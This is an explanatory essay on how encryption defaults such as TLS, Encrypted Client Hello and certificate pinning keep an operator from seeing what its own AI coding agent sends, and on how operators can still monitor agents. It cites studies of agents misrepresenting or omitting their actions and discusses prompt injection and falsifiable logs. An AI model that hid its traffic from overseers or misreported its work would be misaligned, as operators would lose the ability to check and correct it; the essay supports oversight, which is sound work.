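# Security defaults that shield an untrusted AI agent from its own operator

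## Whom security defaults protect

A security default is a protective setting or design rule that applies unless someone deliberately changes it. By default, browsers encrypt their connections to most websites, and operating systems stop one user's programs from reading the memory of another's. Engineers built these defaults to protect people, and the programs people rely on, from eavesdroppers and intruders. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, now run in the same places. The defaults protect an agent as they would any other program, sometimes from the organisation that runs it.

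Suppose a software company runs a coding agent in a container, an isolated environment on one of its servers. An engineer asks the agent to replace an outdated payment module. The agent reads the source code, runs commands, downloads packages and sends much of what it finds to a language model hosted by another firm. The next morning, the security team wants to know what data left the container overnight. The company owns the server and controls the network, so the team can copy every packet that entered or left the container. But the packets' contents are encrypted, and the keys existed only in the programs at each end of the connection. The team can tell that a certain amount of data went to a certain address at 3:10 a.m., but not whether it was a routine bug report or the customer database.

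The company here is the operator, the organisation or person that runs an agent and is responsible for what it does. The provider is the firm that hosts the model. An AI laboratory that runs agents in its own research is both. Users are the people whose work, messages or data pass through the agent or a system it shares; here, they are the engineer and the customers whose records are in the database. An endpoint is the program or device at either end of a connection, where the data are readable. The agent's side is one endpoint and the server it contacts is the other.

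An untrusted agent is one that its operator does not assume will behave well. The agent may make mistakes, or training may have left it with aims of its own. Outsiders may also manipulate it, often through prompt injection, in which they plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes prompt injection and errors that compound over a long task as ways an agent can end up taking consequential actions outside its intended scope.

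Encryption scrambles data so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Web traffic is usually encrypted with TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol in which two endpoints agree on keys and then encrypt what they send each other. TLS leaves the destination's address visible and often its name too, though an extension called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003; RFC 3552) divides the goals of protecting communications into confidentiality (no unintended listener can read the message), integrity (what arrives is what the sender sent) and authentication (the party at the other end is the one intended).

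Sites authenticate themselves with certificates, which are statements signed by a certificate authority that a particular key belongs to a particular site. Authentication can be one-way. Rescorla and Korver compare this to a phone call, in which the caller can be fairly sure of having reached the right number, but the person who answers, without caller ID, doesn't know who is calling. On most web connections, the site presents a certificate and the program contacting it does not, so the exchange doesn't depend on what kind of program is connecting.

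A sandbox, such as the company's container, is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. It protects everything outside from whatever is inside, the opposite of what encryption does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of products that wrap an existing agent in a sandbox, because adding security to the agent itself afterwards is difficult and error-prone. A sandbox can refuse a connection to an unknown address. If it allows a connection, such as one to a code-hosting site the agent needs, it cannot by itself see what passes through, because the encryption starts inside the sandbox and ends outside it.

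### Sound endpoints and a hostile network

The security team's difficulty goes back to an assumption much older than AI agents, that nobody has compromised the end-systems taking part in an exchange. Rescorla and Korver include it in their guidance on how to discuss security in RFCs, the series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the Internet's technical standards. Every RFC has to discuss security. Their guidance uses a threat model, which states what an attacker can do and which threats are out of scope. Designers generally assume the end-systems are secure because protecting against an attack once one of them has been compromised is "extraordinarily difficult", although a good protocol can limit the damage. By contrast, the model gives the attacker nearly complete control of the channel between the ends, including the ability to read any packet, remove or alter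 it without detection, and inject forgeries.

If the endpoints are trustworthy and the network between them is hostile, a protocol should hide content from everyone on the network, and there is no reason to exempt the network's owner. The protocol therefore treats a company that tries to read its own agent's traffic at the edge of the container like any other eavesdropper.

In a January 2020 message in the IETF discussion *Possible new IAB program on Internet trust model evolution*, Rescorla recalled that the two of them had been documenting an existing consensus rather than inventing any of this. *We're gonna need a bigger threat model* (Farrell, 2019) gives a further justification: once designers stop assuming sound endpoints, the analysis quickly becomes complicated, and people tend not to deploy security that is too complicated.

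RFC 3552 also describes a less famous kind of security, systems security, which favours the operator. It says that machines should serve the purposes their owners intend, and that authorised users may not use them however they like. A company may let its staff send email but forbid attachments that contain viruses. An agent that copies the customer database to an outside address would clearly be engaging in what the RFC calls inappropriate usage. The operator's claim to oversee its own machine is therefore old and respectable, but the threat model does not help the owner when the misuse travels over a well-protected connection.

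Between 2019 and 2021 Stephen Farrell, of Trinity College Dublin, and Jari Arkko, of Ericsson, argued that the assumption about endpoints no longer matched the Internet. Farrell wrote that many applications are potential adversaries for somebody. In *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, Arkko and Farrell (2020) extended the point to any endpoint that is compromised, malicious, or at odds with its users' interests. They cited malware in curated app stores, televisions that spied on their owners, and an antivirus vendor that passed its customers' browsing records to a subsidiary, which sold them. Encrypting traffic in transit does not protect the victims in such cases. They thought the success of encryption was partly responsible, because attackers had moved on to easier targets now that so much traffic was unreadable in transit.

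In *Internet Threat Model Evolution*, Arkko and Farrell (2021) propose treating every component of a system as potentially untrustworthy and considering what follows if someone compromises it. They apply this principle even to a closed system whose owner picked all the parts, citing Stuxnet, a worm that operated in a network with no outside connection.

This supports the company with the coding agent less than one might expect. *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) proposed new wording for the 2003 assumption that none of the end-systems in an exchange has been compromised. The new wording still assumes this of one's own end-system, and warns only that the other parties may be compromised or may not act in one's interest. The company's problem is at its own end, a case that the general principle of 2021 covers but the proposed amendment to RFC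 3552 does not.

Arkko and Farrell also had a different beneficiary in mind, the user, whom they wanted to protect from applications and services. Their remedies mostly reduce the number of parties who see anything, by limiting what intermediaries can do and passing information only between the "real ends" of a conversation. Farrell had already rejected letting networks intercept traffic to catch misbehaving applications, because an intercepting box can be adversarial too. That objection seems right on the open Internet, where a stranger may own the box. It is weaker where the operator owns the box, the machine and the agent, and the agent works on the operator's behalf, since the operator then has a fair claim to be the real end. It is strong again when users' private messages run through the same connection.

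None of this became policy. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the long-range design of the IETF's work, ran a programme on the question. Its charter, in the IAB's *Internet Threat Model (model-t)*, aimed at a possible update to RFC 3552 and excluded reducing existing communications security as a goal. Arkko and Farrell's last drafts expired in August 2021. The IAB (2022) closed the programme a year later, adding that the topic "continues to be important". The IETF's publication history for the *Guidelines* (2003) lists no revision since July 2003.

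### The argument in four premises

The case for treating an agent's endpoint differently from a person's runs like this:

1. A default of this kind shields whatever runs at the endpoint.
2. An agent now runs there.
3. The operator cannot rely on the agent's own account of what it did.
4. Monitoring the agent therefore needs evidence gathered outside it.

If all four hold, an operator who leaves the default unchanged goes without that evidence at the very place where the default applies.

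The default protects whatever is at the endpoint. Few would dispute this, since it follows from how the protocols work. TLS checks keys and certificates, so it can establish that an endpoint holds the right key but not what the endpoint is doing. Farrell describes attacks in which intruders obtained certificates for sites they had hijacked, and TLS software accepted the fakes because they were valid under its rules.

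Agents now run at endpoints. Pirch and colleagues adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the loop they describe, the model reads a list of messages and returns a structured request, such as a command to run. A surrounding program, the runtime, carries out the request, adds the result to the list and calls the model again, until the task is done or it reaches a step limit. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenCode can reach files and the command line this way, so the programs they start can open network connections like any others. Pirch and colleagues draw an analogy with operating systems in which the model takes the place of the human user, as an untrusted actor whose actions something else must mediate.

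Findings from 2026 suggest that an operator cannot rely on the agent's own account alone. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports on their sessions with the session records. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, whether the session had gone well or badly. Any summary has to leave things out, so this is not a sign of dishonesty, but a security team that had only the report would miss most of what happened.

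Agents also plainly misstate what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counts 679 cases (10.3 per cent) in which an agent misrepresented its actions. One user later found that an agent had missed one of 15 files it was supposed to update, though it had reported otherwise. Tang and colleagues, whose results appear in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), looked for misalignment in 20,574 coding-agent sessions, and 22.58 per cent of the episodes they found were inaccurate self-reporting. Both percentages are shares of the failures or misalignment episodes found, so they don't give the chance that any particular report is false, which may be quite low. Even so, false reports matter to an operator who has to answer for the agent, because a false one reads much like a true one.

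An agent with something to hide is a harder case. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves a limit on testing agents that choose their self-reports strategically. If an evaluator asks such an agent whether it can tell two inputs apart, a test on both inputs will expose a false claim that it can. But an agent that falsely denies the ability can keep behaving exactly as if it lacked it, so no test of behaviour will refute the denial. The proof concerns abilities, whereas past actions can leave traces outside the agent's own log. Those traces are worth collecting, particularly because an agent that can write to its log can also falsify it.

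Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, build a design around this need and state that the agent is not trusted. They write that an agent that records itself can produce useful telemetry but cannot on its own give a third party proof that nobody can later deny. The tools and services that the agent calls therefore also record each request as they observed it at the boundary, "not as reported by the Agent". The design is for reconstructing events afterwards, and stopping an action midway is out of scope. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it fails if a service refuses to record what it saw, or if the operators of all the roles collude. Their September 2026 draft is an individual proposal with no standing as a standard. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had asked in May for an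 IETF session towards forming a working group.

"Outside" the agent needs a careful definition. The runtime's log of tool calls is outside the model, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* uses such records to check agents' claims about their work. A log is enough for many purposes, but it may show that the agent ran a test script without showing what the script sent. Safeguards may also be poorly separated from the system they protect. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants, leaving coding agents aside as more tightly controlled. All four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so nothing firmly separated the safeguard from input that might subvert it. More broadly, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardening a model is useful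 but often insufficient, and judges security across the whole system instead.

A company that cannot read its agent's connection might get an adequate record from the service at the other end or from the runtime, and would then have less need to open the connection. Gathering the evidence also reduces users' privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that audit records of agents are full of information about the people the agents serve. They want it to be possible to register only a hash of a conversation, a short fingerprint from which nobody can read the text, while the content stays under separate control.

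### Malware, employees and browsers

Operators have dealt with doubtful things at their endpoints before, and it is tempting to file agents under one of the old headings.

Malware benefits from encryption just as an agent does, and nobody would trust it. But the operator did not choose to install it and aims to find and delete it. Until then, the endpoint is compromised in exactly the sense that RFC 3552 sets aside. For malware, the premise most open to dispute is therefore the one about what runs at the endpoint. A well-kept machine does not run malware, so an operator can reasonably focus on keeping it out and leave the defaults alone. Arkko and Farrell would call this optimistic, since they think it is often impossible to keep compromised code out of even high-security systems. Keeping an agent out is hardly an option, because the company installed it on purpose, gave it access to the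 source code, and would lose the work it does by removing it. The same agent may also behave well for months and then become harmful after reading a poisoned web page.

An employee is a closer match for an agent, being authorised, useful and not wholly predictable. The rule that authorised users should not have unrestricted access to the system fits both. Employers rely on employees' accounts of their work all the time, and with some reason, so the premise that the operator cannot rely on such accounts is open to dispute for employees. An employee's weekly summary would probably leave out ten actions in eleven too, but the manager can question the employee, who has a contract and a reputation and will suffer for lying. An agent has no comparable stake in its answer. Monitoring an employee also intrudes on a person, whereas an agent's traffic is private only to the extent that it carries somebody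 else's data.

A browser resembles an agent mostly in how it works, since it opens encrypted connections on someone's behalf and runs code that strangers wrote. Arkko and Farrell use it to show how many interests can meet on one device. The browser has to protect itself against a website's scripts, while the website's owner wants to protect those scripts from the browser. Still, a browser that acts for its user goes where the user sends it and shows the result on the screen. The person whose data are at stake can see much of what is happening from inside the endpoint, so the premise that monitoring needs evidence from outside is weak here. Farrell's objection to interception also applies in full, because the intercepted traffic is the user's own. Even so, browsers allow a good deal of tracking that their users never see, so the dispute still has two sides. And when an agent drives the browser,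 there may be nobody at the screen. The operator then learns which pages the agent opened, and what it typed into them, from the agent's report or from a record kept by something else.

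## What encrypted connections hide from the operator

An operator that wants a record the agent did not write can start with the network. Suppose the software company's 3:10 a.m. transfer went to a code-hosting site that the agent needs for its work. Because the transfer was an HTTPS request, an ordinary web request sent inside a TLS connection, the security team can see only parts of it.

### One request, seen from the network

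To get the site's numerical IP address, the container first sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that answers Domain Name System (DNS) queries. Traditional DNS is unencrypted, so anyone between the container and the resolver can read the name and the response.

The container then opens a connection to that address. Routers need the address to deliver the packets, so it stays visible no matter what else the two ends encrypt. The technology site Notebookcheck points out that an address shared by hundreds of sites at a large provider reveals very little, while a small server with its own address is easy to identify.

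The client then sends the first message of the TLS exchange, the ClientHello. It repeats the site's name in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field, because a server that hosts many sites has to know which one the client wants before it can present the right certificate. The two ends have not yet agreed on keys, so the name is sent unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) calls the SNI perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, leaves unencrypted.

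After that, the observer cannot read anything the agent sends. The encryption hides which repository the agent opened, which account it used and what the files contained. The observer can still see packet sizes and arrival times, which usually show whether the container was mostly sending or mostly receiving and can help identify a destination. Nextgov's *Senator asks NSA to update Americans about VPN spying risks* (2026) describes an analysis of virtual private networks, which route a person's traffic through an intermediate server to hide where it goes. A spy service that watches large parts of the Internet may be able to use timing and amount to match the encrypted data entering that server with the data leaving it.

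Engineers later added two layers that hide the name. One is encrypted DNS, which includes DNS over HTTPS (2018) and several similar protocols. The names a person looks up amount to a rough browsing history, even if every page is encrypted. *4 new ways Android is protecting your network connections* (Bonné and Huang, 2026) warns that eavesdroppers can use these names to build profiles or aim phishing messages. Encrypted DNS hides each lookup on its way to the resolver, but the resolver still has to read it. A company that runs its own resolver therefore keeps its record of lookups, provided the agent's programs use only that resolver.

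The other layer is Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), which the IETF published as RFC 9849, a Proposed Standard, in March 2026. It works in three steps:

1. The site publishes an encryption key in DNS, and the client fetches it along with the address.
2. The client writes two ClientHellos. The inner one has the real name, and the client encrypts it with the key. The outer one has harmless values, such as a name belonging to the hosting provider, and carries the inner one inside it.
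3. The provider's server decrypts the inner message and continues with that. If it cannot, it answers the outer one, and the client sends no data over that connection but may retry with a fresh key.

An observer learns which provider the client contacted, but not which of the provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues use the term "anonymity set" for the sites the observer can't tell apart. A larger set gives better protection, and a site that shares its key with no other site gets none.

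ECH most helps people for whom the name of the site they visit is sensitive in itself. In 2018, Gizmodo reported that Senator Ron Wyden's office had cited the Defense Department's sexual assault helpline and the FBI's tip line as examples while pressing the US government to adopt a forerunner of ECH. *FBI tip line and veterans crisis site among 350 federal web addresses* (Amir, 2026) reported a senator's warning that the tip line was among 350 federal addresses that let network snoops see who visits.

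| Part of the request | Plain DNS and TLS 1.3 | Encrypted DNS added | Encrypted Client Hello added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Name and answer visible | Only the contact with a resolver visible | Only the contact with a resolver visible |
| IP address | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Server name | Real name visible | Real name visible | Only the provider's public name visible |
| Timing and volume | Visible | Visible | Visible |
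| Content | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

Content is hidden in every column, and the newer layers only make it harder, not impossible, to tell where the data went. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) considers a spy agency that stores encrypted traffic in the hope of breaking it later. With ECH, such an agency has to guess destinations from packet timing and sizes, which is noisy and expensive.

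### How many connections hide the name

Most connections still expose the domain name. For *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains on 19 February 2025 and found that 1.1 million (8.2 per cent) offered ECH. On 14 July 2025 they scanned a list of the million most popular domains, and 15.6 per cent of those that responded offered it. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, accounted for 99.99 per cent of the domains offering ECH in both scans.

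Browsers have adopted Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) far more widely than sites have. When a browser has no key for a site, it can send a dummy ECH field, so that networks cannot easily block genuine ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic. Between April and September 2025, Firefox telemetry recorded over 60 billion connections a day with dummy fields and roughly 180 million with genuine ECH, or about three genuine for every thousand dummies. Even so, about one in five Firefox clients used genuine ECH at least once a day.

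Hajda and colleagues also loaded about 150,000 of the sites that offered ECH. The first connection hid the site's name 97 per cent of the time, but 99.74 per cent of full page loads exposed at least one name, usually because the page fetched advertising or other material from a site without ECH. An operator watching an agent browse the web would therefore see many names, though perhaps not the name of the site the agent chose to visit.

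Support for ECH is growing. In April, Ristić (2026) wrote in *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* that OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most web servers, had just added support in version 4.0, which would take years to spread. Android 17 supports ECH by default, but only in apps built for that version with a suitable networking library, according to Notebookcheck. These figures describe people's browsers and phones. A coding agent often works through command-line tools, many of which rely on OpenSSL, so for now its connections probably expose the site's name more often than a browser's do.

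### Pervasive monitoring and managed networks

The IETF's case for hiding such details dates from 2014, the year after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. In *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258), Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig recorded a consensus that widespread, often covert collection of traffic is an attack in the technical sense, whatever the collector's motive, and that protocol designers should mitigate it where possible. They also wrote that making networks unmanageable would be unacceptable. Campling, Vixie and colleagues (2026) cite that passage in *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* when they list the problems ECH causes for schools, companies and network operators.

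ECH, like the rest of TLS, does not distinguish between a company logging where its own container connects and an attacker conducting widespread surveillance. Rescorla and colleagues' example of a passive attacker is a middlebox, a device on the network path, that filters traffic by reading unencrypted packet contents, as many corporate firewalls do.

The company still has some options. In a managed enterprise, administrators could disable ECH through group policy, a centrally imposed setting, if the client software honours it. The company could also intercept and decrypt the connections. A proxy on the path can signal the client to retry without ECH, but the signal works only if the client accepts the proxy's certificate for the provider's public name. That depends on the client's trust store, the list of certificate authorities it accepts.

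Whoever configures the endpoint therefore controls ECH, and owning the network is not enough. This suits the company fairly well, since it built the container and can choose the settings of the software inside. But a coding agent installs software as part of its job. Campling and colleagues name two relevant gaps in central management: programs whose built-in encryption libraries offer no setting to disable ECH, and compromised or malicious endpoints inside the network.

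They complain more broadly that network operators have had to adapt repeatedly. Under TLS 1.2, security devices identified a site by its certificate. TLS 1.3 encrypted the certificate, so the devices used the server name instead, which ECH now encrypts as well. They concede that the name was never proof of the real destination, and that careful operators check it against other evidence. Their best argument is that ECH may reduce privacy, because some proxies use the name to decide which connections to leave unopened, and a proxy that cannot see names may decrypt more of them.

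Ristić accepts that companies may have legitimate reasons to watch their traffic, but he puts them on the same spectrum as governments that censor the Internet. Russia blocks connections that show Cloudflare's public name for ECH, according to Hajda and colleagues. If any network could switch ECH off, censors would do so too. Leaving the decision to the endpoint denies censors that option but lets a company decide for its own machines. This seems a reasonable compromise where the company actually controls the endpoint.

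### The dispute over TLS 1.3

An earlier dispute was about the content of encrypted traffic. Before the IETF completed TLS 1.3 in 2018, data centre operators could record traffic to their own servers and decrypt it later, because many servers used one long-lived private key to set up every connection.

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the server has a secret number *s* and sends *g^s*, and the client picks a secret number *c* and sends *g^c*. Both can now compute *g^(cs)*, from which they derive the session keys, while an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work back from *g^s* to *s*. If the server uses the same *s* for every connection, anyone with a copy of *s* can take *g^c* from a recording and compute the same shared value as *(g^c)^s*. If the server picks a new *s* for each connection and then deletes it, the exchange has forward secrecy, which means the recording stays unreadable even to someone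 who later seizes the server.

TLS 1.3 removed static Diffie-Hellman and the older RSA key exchange, neither of which provides forward secrecy. Forward secrecy had been optional, but according to the digital-rights group EFF, it was already so widely used and valued that the IETF made it mandatory.

Data-centre operators lost a tool they relied on. The European standards body ETSI (2018) said they needed it for compliance, troubleshooting, and detecting attacks such as malware and data theft. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise observed that finance and health-care companies must monitor incoming data for attacks and that TLS 1.3 complicates this. The operators did not consider such monitoring eavesdropping, because the traffic was on their own premises and bound for their own servers.

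BITS, a financial industry group, wanted servers to reuse one Diffie-Hellman key. PortSwigger's *No going back on forward secrecy* reports that the IETF discarded the idea and that BITS took it to ETSI in 2017. A mailing-list post, *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, adds that the IETF had considered it for more than a year without reaching consensus even to start work. In October 2018, ETSI published a variant called eTLS, which used the same messages as TLS 1.3 but with a static server key.

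Critics objected that a single stolen key would expose every session recorded under it. EFF added that the change was invisible, so users could believe they had protection that the server had removed. Gillmor (2018) proposed in *TLS clients should reject static Diffie-Hellman* that clients refuse such connections, but his draft expired the following year. The IETF wrote to ETSI with "serious concerns", mainly that the name of ETSI's variant implied a connection with TLS. ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security and published a version under that name in August 2019.

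The data centre operators' argument is strongest where one organisation owns the client, the server and the network between them. It is much weaker when the client is a bank's customer, who cannot know that the bank keeps a key to all the recorded traffic. NIST's eventual guidance, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025, SP 1800-37), mostly covers the stronger case. It presents working demonstrations for traffic to application servers in data centres that the organisation controls. These include passive decryption, in which monitoring tools receive keys and read copies of the traffic, and "break and inspect", in which a middlebox decrypts the connection. Giving a key a bounded lifetime is one way to limit the damage if it is stolen.

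A static server key would not have helped the security team with the 3:10 a.m. upload, because the server belonged to the code-hosting site. It could help when an agent calls the company's own internal services. For outgoing traffic, the main effect of forward secrecy is that the team has to arrange in advance to save the session keys or read the content. If it only stores the packets, it cannot decrypt them when something later looks wrong.

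### What a list of permitted destinations achieves

The operator can still see each connection's address, timing and volume, and can usually recover the server's name. A company that controls DNS can do this by removing the Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) keys from its resolver's answers. Ullrich (2026), in *Encrypted Client Hello*, describes the blunter method of blocking the type of DNS record that carries the keys. This also prevents the use of QUIC, a newer and often faster way to carry web traffic.

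The company can also restrict the agent to an allowlist, a list of destinations approved in advance. Campling and colleagues describe a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections by default. Programs must send their DNS queries to a designated resolver, which answers only for names on the list, and the firewall permits connections only to the addresses the resolver has returned. Nobody has to decrypt anything, so users lose little privacy. If the list contains only the three sites the agent needs, the agent cannot send the database to a fourth, and a refused attempt is a useful warning.

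Campling and colleagues worry that blocking an address shared by many sites will also block harmless ones. Allowlists have the opposite problem, since permitting a shared address may let the agent reach sites that nobody meant to allow, and ECH would hide which site it had reached.

Even a correct list of sites doesn't show what the agent sends to them. A code-hosting site accepts files from millions of accounts, and an upload to the company's repository has the same address and server name as an upload to a stranger's. Uploads to the model provider are even harder to judge, because the agent has to send it source code and other material all day, so a large transfer is normal. An operator that is also the provider can read that traffic where it arrives, but the software company cannot.

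Traffic volume can help the company catch large thefts, since several gigabytes going to a bug tracker in the middle of the night would stand out. The company could also cap the size of uploads. But a stolen table of 10,000 customers at 100 bytes each is only one megabyte, smaller than many of the screenshots people attach to bug reports. To tell the table from a screenshot, someone has to read the request, either at one of its two ends or at a proxy that decrypts it on the way.

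## Certificate pinning and the list of trusted authorities

A proxy can read an agent's request only if the agent's software accepts the proxy as the site. The proxy presents its own certificate in the site's name, and the software checks that certificate. An attacker on a café's wireless network would have to pass the same check, so designers made it strict.

### How a program checks a certificate

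During the TLS exchange, the server proves that it holds the private key matching the public key in its certificate. On its own this proof is worth little, because anyone can generate a pair of keys and write a bank's name beside one of them, so the program also has to check who signed the certificate. As Google's *Security with network protocols* explains, authorities keep their main key, the root, offline and rarely sign a site's certificate with it. The root signs an intermediate certificate, and the intermediate signs the site's. The server sends this chain to the program, which does three things:

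1. It checks that the certificate names the right site and has not expired.
2. It verifies the signature on each certificate with the public key of the one above it.
3. It looks for the root at the top of the chain in its trust store.

Operating systems keep a list of trusted authorities that programs can share, but some programs bring their own. Android 8 shipped with more than 100 authorities on its list. A program refuses to connect if the root authority behind a server's certificate is missing from the list it uses. Chrome has its own list and also reads the certificates that a user or administrator has added to the machine, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the browser.

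Ristić (2016) pointed out in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?* that any of the hundreds of certificate authorities can issue a certificate for any website in the world. A bank that buys its certificates from a careful authority is still exposed to the careless ones.

With certificate pinning, a program stores fingerprints of particular public keys for a site. It accepts a certificate chain only if the chain passes the usual checks and contains at least one of the pinned keys. A developer can pin a key at any level of the chain. *Avoiding downtime*, a 2024 Cloudflare post by Kozlov, describes the trade-off between strictness and lifespan. Pinning the site's own certificate is strictest, but such certificates increasingly last only 90 days. A root certificate lasts more than ten years, but pinning it allows any certificate that authority issues.

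### The DigiNotar break-in

*Public key pinning*, a May 2011 post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog, ImperialViolet, announced that Chrome 13 would include pins for most Google sites. For those sites, the browser would accept only a few authorities, including Verisign and GeoTrust.

An attack that summer was of the kind the pins were meant to stop. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed it for the Dutch government. An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June and issued the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates. DigiNotar's staff discovered some on 19 July, revoked those they knew of and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem. They had missed one that was valid for any address ending in google.com, which an attacker used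 for weeks to impersonate Google. The investigators counted 298,140 affected IP addresses, a very rough guide to the number of people, and traced 95 per cent of the addresses to Iran.

The certificate passed the ordinary checks because DigiNotar's signature was genuine and software around the world trusted DigiNotar, but it failed Chrome's additional check. On 28 August a Gmail user posted the browser's warning on a Google support forum, and the fraud became public. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

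DigiNotar's logs had been of little help because they were stored on servers the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out malicious activity. A log that an agent can write to has the same weakness.

Like the attacker in Iran, a company's proxy presents a pinned program with a certificate from an authority that is not on the site's short list. Whether the program makes an exception for the company depends on whose instructions it follows.

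### Owner, developer and user

The client in a protocol can be three parties: the owner of the device, the developer of the application and the person using it. Protocol designers write about them as if they were one. On a home laptop, the owner and the user are usually the same person. On a company phone running a bank's app, all three are different, and the employer may want to read traffic that the bank and the employee would both rather keep private.

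Browsers have generally deferred to whoever controls the machine. From the start, Chrome let a locally installed authority override its pins. ImperialViolet gives the practical reason that corporate proxies, parental controls and some antivirus products already relied on such authorities, and Chrome could not realistically break them. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* adds that a proxy can intercept a pinned connection only if someone has already configured the machine to trust the proxy's authority, and that person could just as well alter the browser. Chrome therefore treats the installed authority as consent to interception. Chromium concedes that malware can exploit the same rule.

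That argument depends heavily on what counts as consent. In *Question on Pinning Overrides* (2014), an exchange on an IETF mailing list, Jeffrey Walton objected that people often accept a new authority to use their own device at work or get past a wireless hotspot's sign-in page, without understanding what they have agreed to. The reply was that anyone able to install an authority either has administrative control or has tricked someone who does, and is therefore outside pinning's threat model. That reply is coherent, but it doesn't help someone who accepted an authority just to get through the hotspot's sign-in page.

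The exception is also broad. In a bug report to Mozilla, a Firefox user described installing an authority for a few internal sites and losing pin protection for the rest of the web. Firefox has a setting that always enforces pins, but it is not the default. Chrome ignores locally added authorities when it connects over QUIC, so a company that wants to read the browser's traffic has to stop it from using QUIC.

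Android lets an app's developer decide whether the app trusts certificate authorities added by a user or an administrator. Google announced in *Changes to Trusted Certificate Authorities in Android Nougat* (Brubaker, 2016) that apps built for Android 7 or later would ignore these authorities by default, to protect each app's data and reduce the ways to attack the app. A developer can opt in to trusting them for the whole app or for certain sites. According to Google's *Network security configuration*, an app that accepts user-added authorities still enforces its pins against them by default, except in test builds.

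Both rules make sense where they apply. Phones are personal, and their owners install software from many developers who have good reason to distrust one another. A company's server has an owner who is responsible for what happens on it. The browser rule fits the software company with the coding agent better, because the company owns the container and the data. Under the Android rule, the agent's vendor would decide whether the company may read its own agent's traffic.

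### HTTP public key pinning

Chrome's original pins were built into the browser, so only Google and a few large sites could have them. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), standardised as RFC 7469 in 2015, was supposed to offer the same protection to any site. A site sent its pins in an HTTP header, and the browser remembered them for later visits.

A site that lost its pinned keys would lock out returning visitors until the pins expired. In "hostile pinning", an attacker who briefly impersonated a site with a fraudulent certificate could pin keys of the attacker's choosing, so that browsers later rejected the real site. Ristić supported pinning, but by September 2016 he feared that the standard was too difficult and dangerous to use. SecurityWeek reported that 375 of the million most popular sites used the standard in August 2016. A year later the count had passed 3,000, but almost all of the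 increase came from Tumblr switching it on across its blogs.

Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, announced that Chrome would drop HPKP and later its built-in pins. Google's *Deprecations and Removals in Chrome 67* cited low adoption, hostile pinning and the risk of making sites unreachable. Mozilla followed with *intent to unship* (Keeler, 2019). Chrome kept its built-in pins, however, and Google (2023) reported that it had extended them to Android the previous September.

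Google now says pinning is "rarely worth the risks" for most sites, and its guidance for Android developers advises against it. Pinning usually causes trouble when an authority changes its certificates and the pin no longer matches. Kozlov reported that Cloudflare's customers had as many outages from pinning in the first half of July 2024 as in the last three quarters of 2023 combined. In one migration, almost none of the affected customers had known they had a pin.

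Kozlov recommends shorter-lived certificates, DNS records that name the authorities allowed to issue for a site, and Certificate Transparency, under which authorities enter the certificates they issue in public logs. A site's owner who watches the logs can spot a fraudulent certificate soon after someone issues it, which makes a repeat of DigiNotar much easier to catch. Certificate Transparency also suits operators. Chrome requires log entries only for certificates from publicly trusted authorities, so a company can still monitor traffic through a proxy that its private authority vouches for.

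Google still sees a use for pinning where one organisation runs both the program and the server and their communication is highly privileged. Its examples are browsers, software updates and package managers. A coding agent that talks to its own maker's model seems to qualify too.

### What agent software accepts

The main coding agents nonetheless support company proxies. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code works with TLS-inspecting proxies without further configuration if the proxy's root certificate is in the system's trust store and Claude Code can read that store. This would be impossible if Claude Code pinned its connections and enforced the pins against local authorities. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's coding agent. Google's Gemini CLI runs on Node.js, which does not use the system's store by default,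 but Inventive HQ lists a setting that turns it on.

| Software | Authorities accepted by default | What a company's proxy needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Mozilla's list, shipped with the program, and the system's | Its root in the system's store |
| Claude Code on older versions of Node.js | Mozilla's list only | A setting that names its root |
| Codex CLI | The system's, unless a setting names another file | Its root in the system's store or the named file |
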